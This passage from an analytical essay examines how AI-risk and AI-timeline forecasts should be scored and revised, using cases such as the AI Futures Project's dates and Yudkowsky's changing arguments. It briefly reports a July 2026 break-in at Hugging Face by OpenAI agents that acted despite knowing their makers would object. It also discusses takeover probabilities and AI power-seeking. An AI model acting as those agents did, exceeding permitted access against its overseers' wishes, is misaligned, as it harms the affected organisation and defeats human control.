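|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 4% | 49% | 45% | 40% |

A quiet 2027 should reduce a reader's confidence in Shlegeris's estimate slightly and in Christiano's even less. Sceptics who declare either estimate refuted in November 2027 will be claiming far more than the evidence allows. But a forecaster who repeats a 20 percent warning every year can't keep treating the quiet years as irrelevant. Fourteen of them would lower the probability that such a view is right from 50 percent to below 5 percent. For a view that gives 10 percent a year, the same drop would take 29.

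The calculation assumes a constant risk, which few of these forecasters believe in. Dellinger reports that in September 2026 Christiano gave a catastrophic loss of control a 4 percent chance within one year and 15 percent within three. If the first year passes without one, 11 of the remaining 96 percentage points fall in the next two years, which is about 5.9 percent a year. He could then raise his yearly figure without contradicting himself. That is legitimate only because he published both numbers in advance. A forecaster who gives only a one-year figure and renews it each autumn is much harder to hold to account.

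Scoring forecasts only on whether a catastrophe such as a takeover occurs wastes most of the evidence, because a year without one may still include serious incidents. Suppose an incident like the Hugging Face break-in is 90 percent likely in a given year on the worried view and 50 percent likely on the relaxed view. If these invented numbers were right, a year with such an incident and no catastrophe would move even odds to about 59:41 in favour of the worried view.

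The wording of the forecasts will also make them hard to score. Because Shlegeris's event includes collateral damage, people could argue for years over whether AI had caused a particular war. Christiano's 10 percent makes some allowance for the companies slowing down, and he thought the risk was significantly higher if they went full speed ahead. In a Toronto lecture a few days earlier, he had said that in that case a takeover within three years was something like a coin flip. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also put the odds of superintelligence arriving within a year at roughly one in three if companies keep up their current pace. A pause in 2027 would void these higher figures, because they assume no slowdown, but not the 10 percent.

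Extinction further complicates scoring because nobody would be left to record it. Survivors always look back on a record with no extinction in it, which is a form of survivorship bias. Their survival is still some evidence that the risk was low, although some people conclude that it shows nothing. Similarly, a man who points a revolver at his head without knowing whether it is loaded, pulls the trigger and hears a click has some reason to think it was empty, even though he could never have observed the alternative.

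### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) that governments should not use such numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction by AI has none. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can rely on judgment, but then the number is a guess. The software engineer Jake Gold made the same complaint about Hubinger's estimate in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He argues that the public treats a leading researcher's percentage as expert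 knowledge, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions would not show that someone's forecasts of AI catastrophe are reliable, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1 percent. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better. Underestimating rare events can worsen a score much more. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of her range.

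A direct check for exaggerated forecasts of rare events needs far fewer than a trillion questions. The thought experiment needs that many because the two people answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events, and luck on those questions outweighs the small difference in skill. Suppose instead that someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If she is right, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will. Several hundred such forecasts are therefore enough to detect whether someone systematically exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point still holds, however, since calibration on floods and coups might not carry over to AI.

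The best reply is that the numbers are rough, but policy doesn't need precise ones. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent. Capability forecasters sometimes reason the same way. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent, but they agreed that the world needs a serious plan either way. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who until recently worried more about climate change, points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

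A government that refuses to use a number and does nothing is still acting as if the risk were low. If the estimates are worthless, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is as worthless as the community's 25 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against burdensome measures that fall on particular people, such as a ban on releasing open models. They hold that a government owes those people an explanation and can't base one on a guess. Their argument is much weaker against precautions that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, which would make sense whether the probability of catastrophe were 0.5 percent or 20 percent.

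The reply also holds only if the probability is high enough. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths and a 0.12 percent chance to almost 10 million, and either would justify a large effort. At 1 in 15 million, the public's answer when asked for odds, the expected deaths number about 550.

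## Testing whether forecast dates are revised as evidence requires

Nobody can score most forecasts of catastrophe yet, but forecasters publish new dates for AI capability every few months. Each revision is evidence of how they respond to news, so researchers could detect commitment bias long before any of the dates arrives.

### How commitment could act on a date

In 1976 the organizational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who funds research in one of a company's two divisions. The students then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Those who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, while those told that a predecessor had picked it gave it about $9 million. Staw argued that people put more into a failing course when they are responsible for it, because stopping would mean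 admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

Someone who has staked a career on superintelligence arriving by 2027 would lose almost nothing by moving the date to 2029, compared with giving up the forecast. One would expect such a person to put off revising the date and then to change it as little as possible.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, recorded how they explained their misses. In 1988, for example, he asked them about the future of the Soviet Union, and he interviewed them again once the outcome was known. Experts who had been 80 percent sure were right only about half the time, but few gave up the theory behind their prediction. Some said only the timing was off, or the event had almost happened. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock, or said the conditions for their prediction had never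 been met.

AI forecasters could use all of these defences, and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down already provides one. The defences are sometimes true. The 2018 warning about AI-assisted hacking, for example, was right about the harm but roughly three years early. It is therefore safer to judge forecasters by the numbers they published at the time than by their later explanations.

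### Revisions should not be predictable in direction

As the Forecasting Research Institute's example of the worried forecaster showed, a consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold in the future, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

Someone who clings to an old view breaks this rule by revising too slowly. Suppose new evidence justifies moving from 20 to 60 percent, but every three months she moves only a quarter of the remaining distance. She will publish 30 percent, then 37.5, then about 43, and anyone watching could guess that her next revision will be upward.

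A run of revisions in one direction suggests bias but does not prove it, because the news may keep favoring the same direction. Even if every revision is equally likely to move the date earlier or later, five in a row will all go the same way one time in 16.

### Movement should match the fall in uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a statistical test on the related idea that people should change their minds a lot only if they end up learning a lot. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), where p is the probability the forecaster gives the event. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at even odds and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

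If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next forecast q equals p on average, so the difference averages zero.

Take a forecaster who gives an event 50 percent, then 80, 40 and 75.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
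| 80% to 40% | 0.1600 | −0.0800 |
| 40% to 75% | 0.1225 | 0.0525 |
| Total | 0.3725 | 0.0625 |

Her estimate moved about six times as much as her gain in certainty would, on average, justify. Most of the excess comes from the drop to 40 percent, a large revision that left her less certain than before.

She may still be rational, because honest forecasters sometimes meet contradictory news. Someone who starts at 50 percent and keeps forecasting until the question is resolved has an expected total movement of 0.25. Since movement is never negative, that average alone allows a total of 0.3725 or more up to 67 percent of the time (0.25/0.3725). Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single sequence is suspicious at the usual 5 percent level if its movement reaches about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is nearer 1.31.

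One would expect a committed forecaster's forecasts to move too little, but this is even harder to prove. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he starts with an even chance and 100 days pass without a gaffe, a rational observer's forecast rises from 50 to 100 percent in tiny steps. Although she has updated correctly, her total movement is only about 0.003, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.25.

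Ordinary forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too much. In data on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Underreacting to a striking result is therefore a common error, and does not by itself show that the forecaster had a stake in the old view.

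The test also requires probabilities rather than dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no similar limit applies to a person's expected value for some quantity, because any series of expected values could be rational if the possible outcomes range widely enough. The same caution applies to median years. To test AI timelines, researchers would have to fix an event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, and read its probability off each published distribution. They would also have to pool many forecasters and many questions, because Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. A revision of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to that total, so one forecaster making one such revision every quarter would take 75 years to reach it.

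### When a date keeps receding

A forecast date that always stays the same distance away can be rational, even though it looks like obvious bias. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening every year. The median wait is ln 0.5/ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years. If five years pass without the event, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date is now five years later, and it can keep moving indefinitely. But the probability that the event happens by a fixed deadline must fall as years pass without it. For a deadline ten years from the start, the probability is 65 percent at first and 41 percent after five years without the event.

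This defence works only for someone who is sure of the yearly rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to have a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Her median wait is then about eight years. After five years without the event, the low rate is nearly three times as likely as the high one (0.98⁵ against 0.8⁵), and her median wait grows to about 19 years. If her forecast date moves back only one year for each year that passes, either she never doubted her rate or other evidence, such as rapid technical progress, has offset the change.

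Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. A date in that range makes a predictor's work seem important, but few people will remember to check it. The predictions came from different people over several decades, so the clustering does not show that anyone kept postponing their date. The paper also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, a result Katja Grace later traced to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

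### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published forecast dates often enough to examine how they changed, but the dates refer to several different milestones. One is the "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This milestone is less demanding than AGI, so comparing a date for one with a date for the other would appear to show a revision that nobody made. The medians below come from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts and from its 2026 updates.

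| Milestone | Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

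Before 2025, forecasts moved almost entirely towards earlier dates. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018, a reconstructed figure, to 2027 by the end of 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

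So many revisions in one direction suggest that these forecasters responded too slowly to evidence of rapid progress, which is the opposite of what one would expect from people attached to early dates. AI researchers in general seem to have done the same, since their median date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. However, part of the pattern may be due to selection, because Kokotajlo and Lifland are well known partly for moving to early dates before most people did, and forecasters who moved the other way attracted less attention.

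The revisions of 2025 are the best evidence against commitment bias. Kokotajlo and Lifland were becoming famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, yet within months both had moved their forecasts further from that year. Lifland revised his in July after corrections to the group's model, some prompted by an outside critic, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In January 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027, and a year later he expected it at the end of 2030. His forecast moved back by much more than the one year needed to keep AGI the same distance away.

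According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's new model in December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026 the forecasters were moving back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* had also implied that an automated coder would arrive in 2028.

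One of the April changes was more subjective. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4), more than a third of his total revision. He may have been right, but a subjective estimate like this is the easiest kind to adjust for a forecaster who wants an earlier date.

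The August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter. That fairly describes the change in Lifland's date for an automated coder, which moved about five months earlier, but Kokotajlo's moved seven or eight months earlier. His expected wait fell from about 27 months in April to 15 in August, and the passage of time accounts for less than five months of that drop.

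Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times from February 2025 onwards and then earlier three times, counting November 2026. If the direction of each revision were a coin toss, a series of seven would have at most one change of direction about one time in nine. This is only weak evidence of slow updating, because some of the revisions were tiny and median dates tend to drift later when nothing happens.

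### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In the new forecasts, every author thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. Their probabilities that AGI, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

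The forecasters took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given that speed-up a probability of less than 4 percent. They had lowered their expectations for AI's effect on progress in December 2025, so they had moved too far away from early dates.

The group's previously published model provides a check on the size of the November revision. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A forecast of 2027 is consistent with most of these results, so the researchers do not seem to have overreacted by their own standards.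 But the outcome was so unlikely under the model that it is also a reason to distrust the model, and they could not establish what had gone wrong with it.

The revision in "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" is a poor test of commitment bias, because the evidence and the group's commitments both favored an earlier date. An earlier date strengthens the group's case for a pause and brings the forecast back to the year in the scenario's title.

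In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November revisions but complained that they were late. Many of them looked to him like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He had earlier noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that METR's conclusions matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had already said publicly. If he is right, an observer in September could have predicted the direction of the revisions, so the forecasters had broken the rule against predictable revisions.

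The August post offers him some support. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed programmers got from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, so the extra speed had to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings. The group's simplest model gives May 2028 if each doubling takes five months and November 2027 if each takes 3.6. Kokotajlo's overall median was already November 2027, because he also used a fuller model and other methods, but the faster figure would presumably have made it earlier.

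Waiting for METR was partly reasonable. AI companies have an interest in describing their progress as rapid, so confirmation from an outside evaluator is stronger evidence than another company statement. But a forecaster waiting for confirmation should take seriously the possibility that it will come, and less than 4 percent was a very low probability to give it.

Other forecasters had revised their forecasts sooner. Months before the METR report, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledged a clear error. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he shortened his timelines. Mowshowitz did not go as far as the AI Futures Project. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent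 and worried that some people were overreacting.

### Many forecasts, one source

Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz also covered new forecasts from Paul Christiano and from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

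A reader who counts several forecasters' responses to the same report as separate confirmations will become far too confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, and that a report like METR's is five times as likely if one will arrive then as if one won't. The report should raise his odds from 1:3 to 5:3, or 62.5 percent. If he then reads three forecasters who have responded to that report, and treats each forecast as new evidence of the same strength, his odds rise to 625:3, or 99.5 percent.

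The forecasters also influence one another directly. Cotra works at METR, though not on this report, and she thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post. When Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, he thought this was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Deferring to well-informed colleagues often improves a forecast, but their later agreement then adds little evidence that the forecast is right.

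Outsiders can't fully check the common source because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other AI developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Like the report, METR's public time horizons and the companies' own statements point to faster progress. Still, if METR misread the redacted evidence, a large part of the community will have made the same mistake in the same week.

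### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

In June 2025, the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggested that if the situation still felt basically the same in January 2028, members of the community should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine thought the danger was real but suspected that emotional distress was making it seem more urgent than it was. Valentine compared the community's mood to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher, and likened the proposal to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

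Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong test because most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. An uneventful 2028 would therefore hardly count against them. Another reader answered that the public mostly hears the earliest dates, because forecasts like *AI 2027* get their own websites and videos. The reader argued that if 2028 looked like 2025, people who had relied on such publicity should at least stop trusting it. Habryka agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines.

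Valentine wondered whether Kokotajlo and his co-authors had believed their dates or chosen them to frighten people. Kokotajlo then wrote that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. His median had since moved to the end of 2028, and he found it "really nice, psychologically, to have timelines that are lengthening again". If he meant this, at least one prominent forecaster had an emotional reason to welcome later dates.

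Others who replied suggested better tests. One proposed 2032 or 2034, arguing that spending on computing power can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. Another suggested watching whether companies start building five-gigawatt training systems in 2027 or 2028, since not doing so would be an early sign of a slowdown. A third pointed out that an unchanged world in 2028 would be evidence for later dates but little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes.

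Valentine's post also contains two different conditions. The first is that the situation in 2028 feels as it did in 2025, which already looks unlikely after the Hugging Face break-in and METR's estimate of doubled progress. The second is that there is more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. That would be true in almost any future where AI keeps improving and most people are still alive, so it would count against the community whether or not the danger was real.

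Habryka's objection to the date no longer works as a defense of the AI Futures Project, which now gives better than even odds to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If none has arrived by January 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, a forecaster who gave it 60 percent will have a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. One such miss would not discredit anyone, but moving the date to 2029 on the same extrapolations, with no new evidence, would warrant Valentine's suspicion.

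## Testing whether the reasons for concern change while the conclusion stays

A forecaster can revise her dates promptly and still refuse to give up the belief behind them. Suppose a man is sure that a bridge will collapse because its cables are rusting. When inspectors find the cables sound, he says the foundations are weak and remains just as sure that the bridge will collapse. He has dropped his theory but kept his conclusion, whereas Tetlock's experts kept their theories and blamed the timing.

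He may be right about the foundations. But his confidence evidently never depended on the cables, although he said it did.

### How far an estimate should move

Testing for this kind of commitment requires writing down what each argument predicted, using texts from before the outcome, and what happened, then calculating how far the estimate should have moved.

Suppose two unrelated defects each have a 30 percent chance of making a bridge collapse. The total chance of collapse is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, and it falls to 30 percent once inspectors rule out one defect. Anyone whose estimate stays at 51 percent needs new evidence strong enough to raise the risk from the other defect from 30 to 51 percent. With five unrelated defects at 13 percent each, the total is again about 50 percent, but ruling one out lowers it only to 43 percent.

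Someone with many separate arguments can therefore lose one and remain almost as concerned. But this also means that no single argument could have justified much concern alone, so she should not have presented any of them as decisive. If she was equally confident in all of them, the failure of one is also a reason to trust her judgment of the rest a little less.

The test works only on individuals. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the case for concern had changed since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's argument assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped that assumption but still expected misaligned AI to take control of the future from humans, and others proposed risks unrelated to alignment. A community's arguments can change in this way because new people arrive with new reasons, without anyone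 clinging to an old conclusion.

### From self-rewriting programs to trained networks

Yudkowsky's writings span more than 25 years, so we can check whether his reasons for concern changed while his conclusion stayed the same. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it and that this would probably cause human extinction. He hoped superintelligent AI would arrive first and prevent this.

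Within a few years Yudkowsky came to see AI itself as the danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky gave a more detailed picture in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has some deep insights, writes a program clever enough to reprogram itself, and sets off the explosion.

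Much of that picture has failed, but one part of it looks better now than it did ten years ago.

| Claim in the debate | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small team could build it | Wrong so far: the leading systems come from very large companies |
| It would need little computing power | Wrong so far: companies train their systems in enormous data centres |
| Insight written as code would matter most | Mostly wrong: the systems learn from vast amounts of data |
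| AI would speed up its own improvement | Partly right, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is correct |
| The final leap would be extremely fast | Unresolved |

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, used this history to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's risk estimates extra weight. His post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, also covers the failed forecast of superhuman AI by about 2010 and Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky's institute said could solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel found the reasons given in the Hanson debate far too weak for such an extreme forecast. They included the claims that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte and that small differences in brain design seem to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data had held up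 better, though Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to teach computers common sense that now looks like a dead end.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel as supporting the field's continued expansion but believing that its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers they attracted. In 2022 he put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

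Readers of Garfinkel's post objected that two of his clearest examples were over 20 years old and that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The 2001 forecast also included the caveat that it was "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that the retractions he had read were about Yudkowsky's early failure to see how hard it would be to make AI safe, not about why his dates had been wrong. One reader then found an obscure admission of sorts in a later dialogue, where Yudkowsky makes fun of a "teenaged futurist" who predicted AI for 2020 without giving a probability distribution.

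The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more substantial objection. He thought Yudkowsky probably was overconfident, but that a mixed record is to be expected from someone working on questions nobody has asked before, and that people with cleaner records had mostly made no large claims. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and still take the ideas very seriously, since much of the field had moved towards them. Garfinkel replied that originality and calibration are different skills. If someone gives nuclear war a 50 percent chance, and a crisis then leads everyone else to raise their estimates from 1 percent to 5, the first person may have noticed something important, but that doesn't show 50 percent was right.

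In reflections posted after the debate, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported his main claim well enough and had picked the examples that came to mind first, but he stood by the pattern. Hand-picked misses can't show how often someone is wrong, so they can't support a verdict on Yudkowsky's whole record. They do show that he had twice before expected a new technology to transform or end the world within about a decade, which is relevant to judging his third such forecast.

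Yudkowsky's estimate also rose. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he considered it close to certain. If "close to certain" means 99 percent, the odds went from 1:1 to 99:1. That change is justified only if everything he learned in between was, taken together, 99 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. He did have new reasons for concern, since neural networks are much harder to inspect than hand-written programs and he thought alignment research had made little progress. But the failure of the basement picture should have lowered his estimate, because it removed one of the fastest routes to disaster. The new reasons would have to outweigh that and still leave a factor of 99, which is very large.

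### Which old fears apply to neural networks

In 2023 Nuño Sempere and Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed about how the rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) should change the older estimates. Sempere, who also argued that too few people search for reassuring arguments, thought many early arguments had imagined an idealized reasoning machine, or a far more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. Such a machine might well have alien values, want to dominate the world and improve itself without limit. He could not tell which of these fears applied to the neural networks companies were building, so he lowered his probability of doom to around 10 percent.

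Bensinger thought deep learning made doom more likely because it produces systems whose inner workings nobody understands and gives their makers few ways to control what happens inside. He accepted that AI might now spend a few years at roughly human level before going far beyond it, but he saw no specific way to use those years to prevent disaster. He also thought that people who took comfort from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were repeating a mistake made in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, when people treated weak systems as a reason not to worry. Weak systems are a reason to expect dangerous AI later, and the extra time reduces the risk only if researchers use it to solve the problem.

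Bensinger is right that an AI system too weak to hurt anyone is no evidence that stronger systems will be safe. But Sempere was asking, in effect, whether AI systems have dangerous tendencies at all, and even a weak system can provide some evidence about that. If GPT-3 had shown signs of deceiving its users in pursuit of its own plans, Bensinger would presumably have become more worried, so the absence of such signs should have made him slightly less worried. He said he would not revise his view much without a plausible path from harmless early systems to preventing dangerous later ones, which is a demanding condition to apply only to good news.

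The systems of 2026 are no longer weak, so their behaviour, good or bad, now says much more about what stronger ones will do.

### The dispute over human values

Early writings about alignment often compared AI to a genie. In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther away from it, and the genie grants the wish in a way that kills her. People value many things they never think to mention, so a programmer who tries to list them all will leave something out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

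Language models later turned out to understand such requests quite well. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) divided the old problem into two: producing a usable description of human values, about as good as an ordinary person's judgment, and making an AI pursue it. Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. He concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should see alignment as easier than they had thought.

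Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting those values into the AI's goals. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of expecting that, and that his point was about the separate problem of writing down a usable description of human values. Another critic, commenting on Barnett's post, argued that Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only at or just before superintelligence, and that it had done so much earlier.

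Bensinger admitted elsewhere that he and Yudkowsky had not expected computers to become so good at language so soon, but he denied that this solved much. He was fairly sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that computers would master language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have said that a major part of the problem was solved. Nobody can ask the Yudkowsky of 2008, so this claim has to be checked against the written record.

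That record partly supports both sides. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which supports Barnett. But in its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would also have to be built to pursue them, so it had raised this second difficulty before the first one shrank.

Suppose a good outcome requires two steps. How far the estimate should have moved depends on how someone had divided the difficulty between them.

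| Chance of describing human values | Chance of making AI pursue them | Catastrophe before GPT-4 | Catastrophe if the first step is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

A pessimist about the second step can thus accept all of Barnett's evidence and still put the chance of a bad outcome at 90 percent. But she should say that her estimate has changed, since the chance of a good outcome has doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

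The table treats the steps as independent, but they may not be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants that an AI can know what honesty means without caring about it. He adds that AI now learns such concepts very early in its development, which makes them more likely to shape its motives. If so, progress on the first step also helps with the second, and the pessimist should revise their forecast by more than the table suggests.

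Yudkowsky called deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because it is so opaque. He considered language models possibly a small update in favour, because people might manage to keep readable sentences at the centre of an AI's thinking. One can dispute the sizes of these updates, but he did let some evidence count in each direction.

A later reviewer of Barnett's post wrote more bluntly that the community, the reviewer included, had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, and that many of the first replies had attacked Barnett for things he did not say. The reviewer, who is in their forties, had trouble recalling major changes of mind from adulthood and suspected that this was common. Looking back a year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his main point, that language models usually do what people mean rather than following instructions with disastrous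 literalness.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates that point. The OpenAI agents involved could presumably have explained, if asked, that their makers would object, but they went ahead anyway. This is new evidence that an AI can know what people want and not act on it, and it gives MIRI better grounds for its conclusion than it had in 2023.

### When it is reasonable to keep the conclusion

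New evidence for the replacement argument is a good reason not to lower an estimate, and so is having several independent arguments, but independence is easy to exaggerate. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reviews two arguments for catastrophic risk. The first is that advanced AI is likely to seek power as a means to its goals, and the second is that human-level AI will quickly lead to AI far more capable than any human. These are separate claims, but the second mainly makes the first more dangerous, so evidence that AI does not seek power would weaken both.

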